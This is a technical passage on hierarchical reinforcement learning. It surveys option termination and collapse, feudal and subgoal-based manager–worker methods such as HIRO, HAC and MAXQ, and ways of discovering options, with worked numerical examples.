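These scores don't show that options beat a flat agent. Harb and colleagues built their method on A3C, a flat method whose published scores are higher than theirs at η = 0.02 on every game except *Amidar*. However, the two sets of tests started the games differently.

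In the version shown in the table, η affects only the terminations, and the agent still learns its values from the game's reward alone. In another version, Harb and colleagues subtract the cost from the reward itself, so the manager also has an incentive to avoid states where it would need to switch later. This version's results were more erratic, with *Hero* scores ranging from 0 to 19,745 depending on η.

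The right η depends on the size of the rewards, and Klissarov and colleagues list choosing it as an open problem. Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost a stopgap because it keeps β low without removing what drives it up. This criticism is fair if η only serves to keep options long. But if each decision takes a lot of computation, η accounts for that computation, which the task's reward leaves out.

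Per-decision discounting has a similar effect without η. The manager gains from switching only if the new option is better by more than (1 − γ)V(s), which is 1 per cent of V(s) when γ = 0.99.

Some methods train β on an objective other than return. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains options to end in a small, predictable set of states. A one-step option that can start in many places scores poorly on this measure because it also ends in many places. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) notes that the measure doesn't depend on state values, so it also avoids the comparison that drives β upwards.

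For hierarchies with more than two levels, *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) allows a higher option to end only when all the options below it have ended. Higher options then last at least as long as lower ones, but options at every level can still shrink to one step.

### When longer options shorten the horizon

Even options that don't collapse may fail to simplify the manager's problem. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) give two conditions that problem has to meet. They divide the environment's states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, and treat each block as one state of a smaller, abstract problem. An option starts when the agent enters a block and ends when it leaves.

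The abstraction is realizable if, for every abstract move, some option achieves nearly the same reward and nearly the same discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring block. It is admissible if it never underestimates what an option can achieve. If both conditions hold, the best abstract plan produces near-optimal behaviour, but the guarantee is loose because its bound multiplies errors in the reward by 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

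The abstract problem has its own discount factor, γ̄, and an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ̄) decisions. This is shorter than the original horizon only if γ̄ is below γ. Their Proposition 7 states that in an admissible abstraction, every option satisfies

h ≥ (1 − γ̄) × max(1, V)

from every entrance to its block. Here h is the discounted share of time that the option spends in the block, which is 1 − γᵏ if it leaves after exactly k steps. V is the discounted reward it collects there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, both for a step in the environment and for a decision in the abstract problem.

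The inequality contains two limits on γ̄:

- **Moves between blocks must be slow.** Leaving a block after k steps discounts later rewards by γᵏ, while an abstract move discounts them by γ̄ at least once. If γ̄ were below γᵏ, the abstract problem would undervalue everything beyond the block. The fastest exit therefore sets the limit.
- **Rewards must be sparse.** If the environment pays 1 at every step and the abstract problem can pay at most 1 per decision, the abstract problem needs as many decisions as there are steps to account for all the reward.

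Suppose the robot's corridor consists of ten-step sections, and one-way doors let it leave each section only at the far end. If the only reward is 1 for the delivery, γ̄ can be as low as 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. The table compares this with three variations.

| Corridor | Fastest exit | Discounted reward from crossing a section | Lowest possible γ̄ | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way doors, reward of 1 on delivery | 10 steps | 0.91 at most | 0.904 | 10.5 decisions |
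| Two-way doors, reward of 1 on delivery | 1 step | 0.91 at most | 0.99 | 100 decisions |
| One-way doors, reward of 1 at every step | 10 steps | 9.56 | 0.99 | 100 decisions |
| One-way doors, reward of 0.1 at every step | 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.904 | 10.5 decisions |

The two-way corridor fails the condition on speed because a robot that has just entered a section can step straight back out. Most buildings let a robot turn round in a doorway, so this condition is very strict. The condition on rewards is less strict than it sounds. In the last row the robot receives a reward at every step and still meets the condition, because the total for a section stays below the abstract problem's limit of 1 per decision.

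An option should also take about the same time from every entrance. In an example from Cipollone and colleagues, an exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. At γ = 0.95, the discount is 0.57 from the nearer entrance and 0.34 from the farther one, so a single abstract move can't represent both accurately.

When the horizon does shrink, it shrinks in decisions, not in steps, so a distant reward has the same weight as before.

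### Signs that options are too short or too long

Logging when each option ends and which one comes next makes a collapse easy to detect. The average duration falls towards one step, and the average termination probability rises towards 1. The engineer also needs to know how often the manager chose the same option again, because an agent that ends "ten steps forward" at every step and immediately restarts it appears to be following a long option but is making a decision at every step. If one option accounts for almost all the steps, the manager has stopped making meaningful choices.

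Liu and Jing's comparison can show whether option length matters. An engineer trains a second agent in the same way, but forces every option to end after one step. If the second agent performs as well as the original, any benefit of the options comes from something other than their length.

An engineer can test whether options are too long by running the trained agent again with interruption allowed. In the landmark example, interruption cut the journey from 600 steps to 474, so committing to each option had made it 27 per cent longer. The options should have ended sooner in the states where Q(s, o) is below V(s). If interruption makes the agent perform worse, the likely causes are inaccurate value estimates or per-decision discounting.

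When options have a time limit, it is useful to measure how often they reach it. An option that often runs out of time while making progress needs a longer limit, but one that repeatedly runs out of time in the same place is probably stuck.

With per-decision discounting, a change in the average duration also changes the objective, so a collapse can lower performance for that reason too.

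## Training a manager to set subgoals and a worker to reach them

The option-critic trains both levels on the task's reward alone, and its options tend to collapse. Another family of methods gives the worker a reward of its own. The manager picks a subgoal, such as a point ten steps ahead, and the worker earns reward for getting there. This gives the worker frequent feedback even when the task gives reward only at the end. But the manager and the worker usually learn at the same time, so what each should do depends on what the other has learnt so far.

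### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) describes a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and decides how to reward it.

The first is reward hiding, which means that a manager rewards the worker for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was a good one. If the manager sends the delivery robot to a broken lift, the worker still earns its reward on arrival. If the worker disobeys and happens to find the right door, it earns nothing. Because even mistaken orders give the worker useful practice, it can become good at short trips before the robot has ever completed a delivery.

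The second rule is information hiding, which gives each level only the information it needs for its own choices. The manager's input divides the building into a few large areas and leaves out the worker's individual movements. In a hierarchy with more levels, the worker's input also leaves out the order its manager is following. Each level then has fewer states to learn about. But what happens next can depend on details missing from the manager's input, and Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a task impossible to solve.

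The test used a maze of 32 by 32 cells, divided into quarters, with each quarter divided again, and so on. Each area had a manager, which could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current area. A manager updated its values only if every level below had done as ordered.

At first, the feudal system took longer to reach the goal than flat Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. It wasted moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong area. Later it learnt much faster, because a manager could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the agent was again slow at first, as it kept searching the old place, but it then explored efficiently because the lower levels had already learnt to move around the maze. Tests on other mazes suggested that the feudal system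 overtakes the flat one sooner when the task is more complex. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either system, so the size of the difference is less informative than the pattern.

The worker in this system has to learn to reach every subgoal its manager might set, including useless ones. This is inefficient for a single fixed task, but it helps when the goal changes.

### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets and colleagues built a version with neural networks that learns its own subgoals from the screen of a video game. At each step, the agent chooses an action as follows:

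1. The manager converts the observation into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training.
2. The manager outputs a goal, which is a direction in the space of latent states. It doesn't name a particular state to reach.
3. The network adds up the goals from about the last ten steps and converts the sum into 16 numbers.
4. The worker produces 16 numbers for each available action. The better an action's numbers match those from the goals, the more likely the agent is to take that action.

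The worker's own reward depends on whether the latent state has moved in the directions the manager chose:

r = (1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

Here sₜ is the latent state at step t, gₜ₋ᵢ is the goal from i steps earlier, and the sum runs from i = 1 to c, with c = 10. The cosine is 1 if the latent state moved exactly in the goal's direction, 0 if it moved at right angles, and −1 if it moved the opposite way. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. A single direction, such as "swim up for air" in a submarine game, can also be useful in many places.

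The manager learns from the game's reward. Its update changes the goal in proportion to

A × ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

where A is the return minus the manager's estimate of it, and ∇ is the change in the network that would raise the cosine fastest. Suppose the goal pointed east, but over the next ten steps the latent state moved north-east. If the return was higher than expected, training turns the goal towards north-east. If it was lower, training turns the goal away from north-east. The manager therefore learns from the direction the agent actually took. The derivation assumes that the worker's movements cluster around the goal's direction, and the worker's reward helps to make that true.

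On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hierarchical agent completed the first room in under 200 million training steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A flat network with memory needed over 300 million steps to complete the same room, which is worth 400 points, and its score stayed there until about 900 million steps. The manager's discount horizon was ten times the flat agent's, so the two agents differed in more than hierarchy.

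On the other Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tested the manager and the flat agent with the same two discount factors. The hierarchy scored far higher on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, and its best score on *Frostbite* was seven times that of the other agents. It made no difference on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*, and the flat agent did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute the results on *Seaquest* and *Breakout* to rewards that come soon after the actions that earn them. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they give little indication of how often either method fails.

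### Why the manager's target moves

When the manager sets a subgoal 10 steps ahead, the result depends on the worker. An untrained worker may stop halfway to a subgoal that a trained one would reach, so the same manager action in the same state leads to different places as training goes on. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) identify two causes of this moving-target problem: the worker's policy changes as it learns, and the worker takes random actions to explore.

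The problem is worst for methods that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. These off-policy methods need far fewer steps in the environment than methods that use only fresh experience, but the stored experience comes from earlier versions of the worker.

Suppose the delivery robot is 990 steps along its route and has ten steps left in the episode. Training counts no reward after the episode ends. The manager sets the subgoal "10 ahead", which is the door. The worker drives forward for six steps and then stands still for four.

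The worker's reward, as in HIRO, is minus the distance left to the subgoal after each step. It earns −9, −8, −7, −6, −5 and −4 while driving, and another −4 for each step of standing still. The total is −55, compared with −45 for driving all the way. Take the first step on which it stood still, and suppose its value estimate at that point was −6 for both driving on and standing still. At γ = 0.99, the target for standing still is

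−4 + 0.99 × (−6) = −9.94

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from −6 to −6.39, so the worker now prefers to drive on.

The manager's reward for the ten steps is 0 because the parcel didn't arrive. The episode has ended, so there is no later value to add, and the target is also 0. If the manager's estimate for "10 ahead" was 0.8, the update lowers it to 0.72.

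The reward of 0 was accurate for the worker that made the attempt. But once the worker has learnt to drive the whole way, "10 ahead" earns a reward of 1, while the stored record still shows 0. Each time the learner reuses that record, it lowers its estimate of the value of "10 ahead", which is now the best subgoal.

Dayan and Hinton's managers avoid this error by learning only from attempts in which the lower levels carried out their commands. Early in training, this leaves the higher levels with little to learn from, and in the maze system the lower levels did learn first.

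### Relabelling old subgoals

HIRO keeps the old record but replaces its subgoal with the one that would make the current worker act most like the old worker did. Nachum and colleagues approximate this by comparing ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the actions the current worker would have taken in the recorded states and adds up their squared differences from the recorded actions. It keeps the candidate with the smallest sum.

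Suppose the robot's current worker drives at full speed to its subgoal, stops there, and reverses if it overshoots. Driving forward is action 1, standing still is 0, and reversing is −1.

| Candidate subgoal | What the current worker would do in the recorded states | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ahead | drive forward on all ten steps | 4 |
| 6 ahead | drive forward on six, stand still on four | 0 |
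| 4 ahead | drive forward on four, stand still on one, reverse on five | 9 |

The record therefore becomes "6 ahead earned 0", which is also true of the current worker, and it no longer lowers the estimate for "10 ahead". The rewards and states in the record don't change. The match is usually less exact, because there may be no subgoal that makes the current worker repeat the old actions. Nachum and colleagues also tried weighting each record by how likely the current worker was to repeat the recorded actions. This removes the bias in theory, but the weights varied too much to be useful.

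HIRO also represents subgoals differently from FeUdal Networks. Its manager sets a target change in the robot's observed position and posture rather than a direction in a learned latent space, so the worker's reward is meaningful from the first step of training.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". After 10 million steps, it succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at walking round a U-shaped corridor, 92 per cent at a task that involved pushing a block out of the way, and 66 per cent at pushing a block into a gap and walking across. Without relabelling, the agent could still do quite well, but it did clearly worse on the two tasks with blocks. A version of HIRO with the main features of FeUdal Networks never succeeded on any of the three tasks. Nachum and colleagues didn't have the original FeUdal Networks code, so the comparison is better evidence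 for using observed positions as subgoals than against FeUdal Networks as a whole.

### Hindsight and subgoal testing

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), introduced by Levy and colleagues, trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect. If the manager sets a subgoal 10 steps ahead and the robot stops after six, HAC records the subgoal as six steps ahead, because a perfect worker given that subgoal would have ended up in the same place. The manager receives −1 for each subgoal until the robot reaches its destination, and 0 for the one that gets it there. This reward doesn't depend on the path the worker took, so it stays correct as the worker improves.

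HAC also stores copies of each attempt with a different goal. The place where the robot stopped becomes the worker's subgoal in one copy and the destination of the whole trip in another. Each level therefore gets at least one example of success from every attempt, even if the robot has never made a delivery.

The manager learns nothing from these records alone about subgoals that are too far away. If the worker has at most H steps per subgoal, every relabelled subgoal is one that the robot reached within H steps. The manager's network may then wrongly give a high value to a point 200 steps away.

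HAC solves this by testing some of the subgoals, 30 per cent of them in Levy and colleagues' experiments. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without random exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H, with no later value added. With H = 10, failing a test of "10 ahead" gives −10. An impossible subgoal only produces penalties, so its value falls towards −10. A subgoal that the worker could learn to reach loses less value, because relabelled successes outnumber failed tests.

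When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the managers always learnt to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in time, and gave those subgoals high values. Penalising every miss, including those due to random exploration, also made the agent perform worse, probably because the managers set subgoals too close by, so each task took more decisions.

With all three techniques, agents with two levels did better than flat agents on every task, and agents with three levels did better still. HAC also beat HIRO at balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and making the ant walk. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) found all three techniques effective and adopted them. However, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared ways of relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze and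 found that HIRO's worked better than HAC's. Agents using either method learnt faster than agents without relabelling.

These results can both be right. Levy and colleagues compared complete algorithms, and HAC had the extra examples of success, which HIRO lacks and which help most when rewards are rare. The later study compared the relabelling methods themselves. The evidence for using some form of relabelling is stronger than the evidence for preferring one method over the other.

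### Rewarding the worker for the subgoal or for the task

The worker's reward comes only from the subgoal in HIRO and only from the task in the option-critic. The h-DQN agent shows how rewarding the worker only for subgoals can help when the task itself almost never gives a reward. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb down ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key, worth 100 points, and then reach a door, worth 300. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) scored 0 because it almost never reached the key.

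The h-DQN manager chooses an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, and the worker earns reward for touching it. The manager learns from the game's points. Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the worker for about 2.3 million steps on randomly chosen objects. This also reduces the moving-target problem, because the worker is fairly reliable before the manager starts to learn. They then trained both levels together for another 2 million steps. The agent learnt to fetch the key and open the door, scoring about 400 points per episode.

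The agent succeeded partly because engineers built an object detector that gave it a short list of sensible subgoals. FeUdal Networks had no such list, but two of the subgoals it learnt were in roughly the same places as the ladder and the key.

Nachum and colleagues could not get the option-critic to work on the ant tasks, even after trying several versions. They think it failed mainly because its lower level learns only from the task's reward, which makes it hard to learn to walk. A worker that earns reward for each small movement towards a subgoal can learn to walk before the robot reaches its destination.

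Vezhnevets and colleagues combined the two rewards by training the worker to maximise the game's return plus α times the return from following goals, where α is between 0 and 1. Removing the game's reward from the worker lowered the scores, though less than their other changes to the training method did. Higher values of α gave better scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but on some other games the best value was below 1.

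Whether to reward the worker only for reaching subgoals or also for the task depends on how good the subgoals are. If the worker is rewarded only for reaching subgoals, it can't make up for a bad one, so the manager has to learn which subgoals lead to a delivery. If the worker also receives the task's reward, it can take a useful shortcut, but it has a reason to ignore the manager and its own incentive to act for rewards beyond the current subgoal.

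### How MAXQ divides the value

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) keeps the value of a subtask separate from the value of what comes after it. A programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. The value of starting subtask a from state s, as part of a larger task i, is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

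V is the expected reward while the subtask runs. C, the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of the subtask to the end of the larger task, discounted back to when the subtask begins.

Dietterich's example is a taxi that loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger, with no discounting. The passenger is one square away, so fetching them takes one action to move and one to pick them up, and V is −2. The delivery takes eight more actions, so C is 20 − 8 = 12 and the total value is 10. If the passenger wants to go somewhere else, C changes but V doesn't, so the agent can reuse what it has learnt about fetching passengers.

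MAXQ finds the best policy for each subtask given the policies of the subtasks below it, a result that Dietterich calls recursively optimal. The combined policy can still be worse than the best one the hierarchy allows, because MAXQ optimizes each subtask without accounting for what happens after it ends. The programmer can correct for this by adding a training-only reward, called a pseudo-reward, for ending the subtask in a good state.

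### Signs that subgoals are failing

The most useful measurements are how often the worker reaches its subgoals, how far away they are, and how the task's return changes over time. It helps to record the success rate separately for each kind of subgoal, as Kulkarni and colleagues did for the key, the ladders and the doors, because an average can hide one that the worker never reaches.

A worker that rarely reaches its subgoals may simply need more training, but if the subgoals are also far away, the manager is probably setting unreachable ones. The engineer can check by turning off exploration and giving the worker subgoals at a range of distances. If the worker reaches only the near ones and the manager still gives high values to the far ones, the manager needs subgoal tests or a limit on distance. HIRO, for example, restricts each change in the ant's horizontal position to 10 units in either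 direction. Impossible orders are also a reason to set a time limit, which Dayan and Hinton needed for managers that ordered a search in the wrong region.

A worker that ignores its subgoals behaves much the same whatever the manager chooses. The task's return can still look good, particularly if the worker also receives the task's reward, so the return alone isn't enough to detect the problem. Vezhnevets and colleagues checked for it directly in *Seaquest* by taking one goal from a recorded game, giving it to the worker for a whole episode, and repeating this with other goals. The submarine went to different parts of the screen, and one of the goals made it surface for air. Their network also has no constant term in the step that converts goals into numbers for the worker, so the worker can't replace the manager's input with a fixed value. This ensures that the goal affects the choice of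 action, though the worker may still not follow it.

If the worker reaches most of its subgoals but the task's return stays low, the manager may be choosing subgoals badly, or the worker may be reaching them in a way that hurts the overall task. In an example from Dietterich, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. The upper door is 2 steps from the goal and the lower door is 6. If the robot starts 4 steps from the upper door and 2 from the lower one, a worker trained only to leave the room quickly takes the lower door, and the trip takes 8 steps instead of 6. Pseudo-rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would fix this, but the programmer would have to know those values in advance.

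A careless definition of success can even prevent the robot from finishing. In the same example, suppose the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most positions, so the robot leaves. The subtask for the first room then sends it back to the second, and the robot repeats this loop indefinitely while completing every subtask. The loop disappears if only reaching the goal counts as success in the second room.

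## Finding subgoals worth reusing

Engineers supplied the hallway options in the four-room gridworld and the list of objects for h-DQN. In an unfamiliar building, an agent has to find its own options, so it needs some measure of which ones are good. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can lead to different options in the same building. The choice of measure also matters for instrumental incentives, because some measures favour states that are useful for many goals.

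### Bottlenecks and betweenness

A bottleneck is a state that connects two parts of an environment, such as a doorway between rooms. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for bottlenecks by finding states that are common in an agent's successful attempts at a task but not in its failed ones. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, point out that this search can't begin until the agent has succeeded at least once, and usually needs many more successes. It also misses any doorway that isn't on the way to the current goal.

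Their own measure covers journeys between all pairs of states. The betweenness of state v is

B(v) = Σ [σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ] × wₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight wₛₜ lets an engineer count some pairs of states more than others. A state becomes a subgoal if it scores at least as high as all its neighbours.

Suppose two rooms of four cells each have a one-cell doorway between them:

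```
A   B   door   E   F
C   D    ##    G   H
```

With equal weights, and counting each pair of cells once, the doorway has the highest score, 16, because all 4 × 4 journeys between the rooms pass through it. Cell B scores 15 for being on every journey from A, C or D to the doorway or the other room, plus a half for being on one of the two shortest paths between A and D. Its mirror image, E, also scores 15.5, and no other cell scores above 3.

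In rooms of three by three cells or more, B and E rank above the doorway because more paths within each room pass through them. The same happened in Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid. An option that ends one step from the doorway is nearly as useful as one that ends in it.

Şimşek and Barto gave an agent 100 tasks in this grid, each with a randomly chosen goal. The agent learned much faster with options for reaching the high-betweenness cells than with single moves alone. Options for reaching random cells helped much less. In noughts and crosses, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position was one from which the agent could create a fork, a double threat that the opponent can't block.

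### Eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, find options from the overall shape of the environment. They treat the states as a graph, with links between states that are one action apart, and describe it with a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − A

A records which states are linked, and D records how many links each state has. An eigenvector of L assigns a number e(s) to every state. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change gradually from one state to the next, so they capture large-scale features such as separate rooms. Machado and colleagues use a version of L that adjusts for the number of links.

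Each eigenvector defines a reward for moving from s to s′:

r = e(s′) − e(s)

The best policy for this reward is an eigenoption. It moves towards higher values of e and ends when no action leads to further gain. Reversing the signs of e gives a second option that moves towards lower values.

In the two-room grid, the eigenvector that separates the rooms is 1 at C, 0.91 at A and D, 0.82 at B and 0 at the doorway. The second room has the same values with a minus sign. An agent that follows the eigenoption from H, in the second room, walks through the doorway, where the values rise most steeply, and stops only at C, the far corner of the first room. In the four-room gridworld, the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

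Options that end in varied places help exploration. Machado and colleagues measured the average number of steps a random walk takes between two randomly chosen states. In the four-room gridworld, options for reaching doorways increased this number, because the agent kept going from doorway to doorway and rarely reached the corners. The first few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, but adding more eventually made it much better than it was with single moves.

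Doorway options can still speed up planning, because a planner compares every action and ignores options that don't help. But an agent that explores at random carries out whatever it picks, so one long option can undo dozens of single moves. The best set of options therefore depends on whether the agent uses them to plan or to explore.

Computing eigenvectors directly requires a map of all the states. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) describes later methods that approximate the eigenvectors, so researchers can use eigenoptions with neural networks.

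### Empowerment and varied skills

Another approach rewards an agent for having many options with different results. The measure is empowerment, which *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes as the agent's influence over its environment. For an agent that starts in s₀ and follows option o until it ends in s_f, the quantity to maximise is

I(o; s_f | s₀) = H(s_f | s₀) − H(s_f | o, s₀)

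H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the options end in many different states, and the second is small when each option's end state is predictable.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) turns this into a reward by training a second network to predict which option the agent followed. The agent picks an option with probability p and follows it to its end. The second network then takes the start and end states as input and assigns the correct option a probability q. The agent's reward is log₂(q/p).

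Suppose the robot has four options and picks each with probability 1/4. If they all end in different places and the network guesses perfectly, each option earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of them end at the lift, the network can only give each a probability of 1/2, so those two earn 1 bit each and the average falls to 1.5 bits. Training therefore pushes one of them to end somewhere else.

The agent could also raise its average reward by picking the options that are already easy to identify, which would leave the others with little practice. *IR-VIC* (2019) keeps p, the distribution over options, fixed, as Eysenbach and colleagues did when they trained agents to acquire diverse skills.

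The table compares three measures in the two-room grid. For empowerment, the options last at most two steps and end predictably, so the score is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

| Cell | Betweenness | Size of eigenvector entry | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 16 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| B or E | 15.5 | 0.82 | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| A, D, F or G | 3 | 0.91 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
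| C or H | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 bits |

The doorway ranks first by betweenness and two-step empowerment, while the far corners rank first by the eigenvector. If options can last six steps, the doorway no longer ranks above the other cells by empowerment, because the agent can reach all nine cells from any of them.

### Learning options from the task's reward

The option-critic has no separate measure of a good option. It adjusts each option's policy to increase the task's return, using the value of taking action a in state s while following option o. As Riemer and colleagues set it out, this is the expected reward plus γ times the value on arrival in the next state s′:

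U(s′, o) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

Let β, the option's chance of ending in s′, be 0.25. If continuing is worth 0.5 and choosing again is worth 0.6, the value of arriving in s′ is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525. An action inside an option therefore gets credit for rewards that come after the option ends.

This method needs no map or subgoals, but the delivery robot has nothing to learn from until the first parcel arrives. The objective also doesn't favour options that would be useful for other tasks, and the learned terminations tend to collapse.

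### Finding options inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) look for options in a network that has already learnt to imitate other agents. Like a language model, the network generates a sequence one item at a time. Reinforcement learning usually fine-tunes such networks by varying individual outputs and reinforcing the sequences that earn reward, which fails if random variation almost never produces a complete solution.

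Kobayashi and colleagues tested their method on two tasks in which an agent must visit coloured cells in a set order. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and 0 otherwise, and visiting a cell of the wrong colour ends the episode.

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 7 by 7 cells, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4 by 4 cells, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| Actions | four moves | forces at the robot's eight joints |
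| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Sequences in the recordings | 6 colours | 3 colours |
| Test sequence | 12 colours | 4 colours |

In the grid world, each subgoal is a pair of colours, so the test sequence has six subgoals and the recorded ones have three. None of the test sequence's changes from one subgoal to the next occurs in the sequences used to train the network.

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents, without rewards or subgoal labels. They used a transformer, the usual design for language models, for the grid world and a recurrent network for the ant. They then froze the network's parameters.

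Each layer of the network reads a list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. In the grid world, a simple classifier predicted the expert's current subgoal from these numbers, and its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle layers. Its predictions became more confident as an episode went on, because the first few moves often fit several destinations.

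Changing these numbers can also change the agent's destination. If e is the list at one layer, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced it with

e + Ue

where U is a matrix that acts as a controller. They trained one controller for each subgoal, using labels. Switching the controllers on in the right order solved the longer test tasks at a high success rate, and it worked best near the middle of the network.

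**The metacontroller.** The next step was to learn the controllers without labels. A second network, the metacontroller, produces them in three stages:

1. An encoder proposes a code of eight numbers. During training, it has access to the whole recording, because later steps can reveal where the expert was going.
2. A switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1. The code becomes β times the new proposal plus (1 − β) times the previous code, so β = 0 keeps the old code and β = 1 replaces it.
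3. A decoder converts the code into a controller U, which changes the residual stream.

Training rewards the metacontroller for helping the frozen network predict the expert's actions. A penalty keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard normal. This limits how much information about the future each code can carry, and makes it likely that a randomly drawn code will later produce sensible behaviour.

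After training, β was almost always near 0 or 1, and it rose to 1 when the expert changed subgoal. Unlike the deliberation cost, the objective does not penalise switching. To check what the codes meant, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when the ant reached a colour and reused them on other maps. Applying such a code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached the colour from 23 to 36 per cent. When the change of subgoal had not appeared in training, the share rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes therefore carry over to new situations, but not reliably.

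**Internal RL** then applies reinforcement learning to the codes instead of the actions. A new policy replaces the encoder, which can't run on a live task because it requires future data. The policy takes the residual stream as input and chooses a code, which stays active until β passes a threshold. Training updates only this policy, so it is the manager, and the frozen network with its controllers is the worker.

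The learner compares each episode's total undiscounted reward with the batch average. Ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments uses the same rule, so both methods count reward over the same training span. They differ in decision horizon, since the learner makes about six choices of code in a perfect run of the grid world, while ordinary fine-tuning makes one choice per move.

Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks. None of the alternatives learnt to solve either task within a million episodes:

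| Method | Difference from internal RL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | chooses single actions, with no metacontroller | about one success in a million attempts at the start |
| CompILE, an earlier method | finds options from raw recordings instead of the residual stream | failed to learn |
| Forced switching | picks a new code at every step | many early successes, but no further learning |
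| Joint training | trains the sequence model and metacontroller together | success stayed close to zero |

Kobayashi and colleagues plot the success rates over 30 runs per method but don't state the final figures. They divide the ant's success rate by the expert's, which is 70 per cent, so a score of 1 means the ant completes the task 70 per cent of the time.

The run with forced switching separates the effect of exploration from that of credit assignment. Steering the network with random codes was enough to produce early successes, but the agent couldn't build on them when it was forced to choose a new code at every step. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that learning from single actions adds noise at every step, so the noise grows with task length. Learning from one code that covers many steps avoids this.

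Joint training usually produced a single switch at the start of the episode, which resembles the collapse to one option in the option-critic. Kobayashi and colleagues favour the explanation that a frozen network already represents the subgoals internally, so switching codes when the subgoal changes is the easiest way to improve its predictions.

The method depends heavily on its recordings. The designers built both tasks from subgoals, and the experts pursued those subgoals one after another. The sequence model tolerated random mistakes by the experts, but the metacontroller found better codes when the recordings were close to optimal. Internal RL therefore shows how to recover and recombine options from good demonstrations, which an agent exploring an unfamiliar building alone does not have.

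### Usefulness across many tasks

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best hierarchy as the one that lets an agent find solutions fastest across a set of tasks. Specifically, it minimises the geometric mean of the number of random attempts needed to solve a task or subtask. This hierarchy also gives the shortest description of all the solutions, because the agent can store a subtask once and reuse it.

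Suppose a route takes ten moves, the agent has four choices at each step, and only one sequence is correct. An agent choosing at random needs 4¹⁰ tries on average, or about a million. If an option covers six of the moves, the agent has to get only five choices right, each out of five, which takes 5⁵ tries, or about 3,100. Learning the option itself takes 4⁶ tries, or about 4,100, but the agent learns it only once and can reuse it in every route that includes those six moves.

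An option that the route doesn't use makes the search harder. The agent still needs ten correct choices, but now chooses from five possibilities each time, so the average rises to about 9.8 million tries. Solway and colleagues saw both effects in a simulated set of rooms. An agent with options for reaching doorways learnt much faster than a flat agent, while one with options for reaching corners learnt much more slowly.

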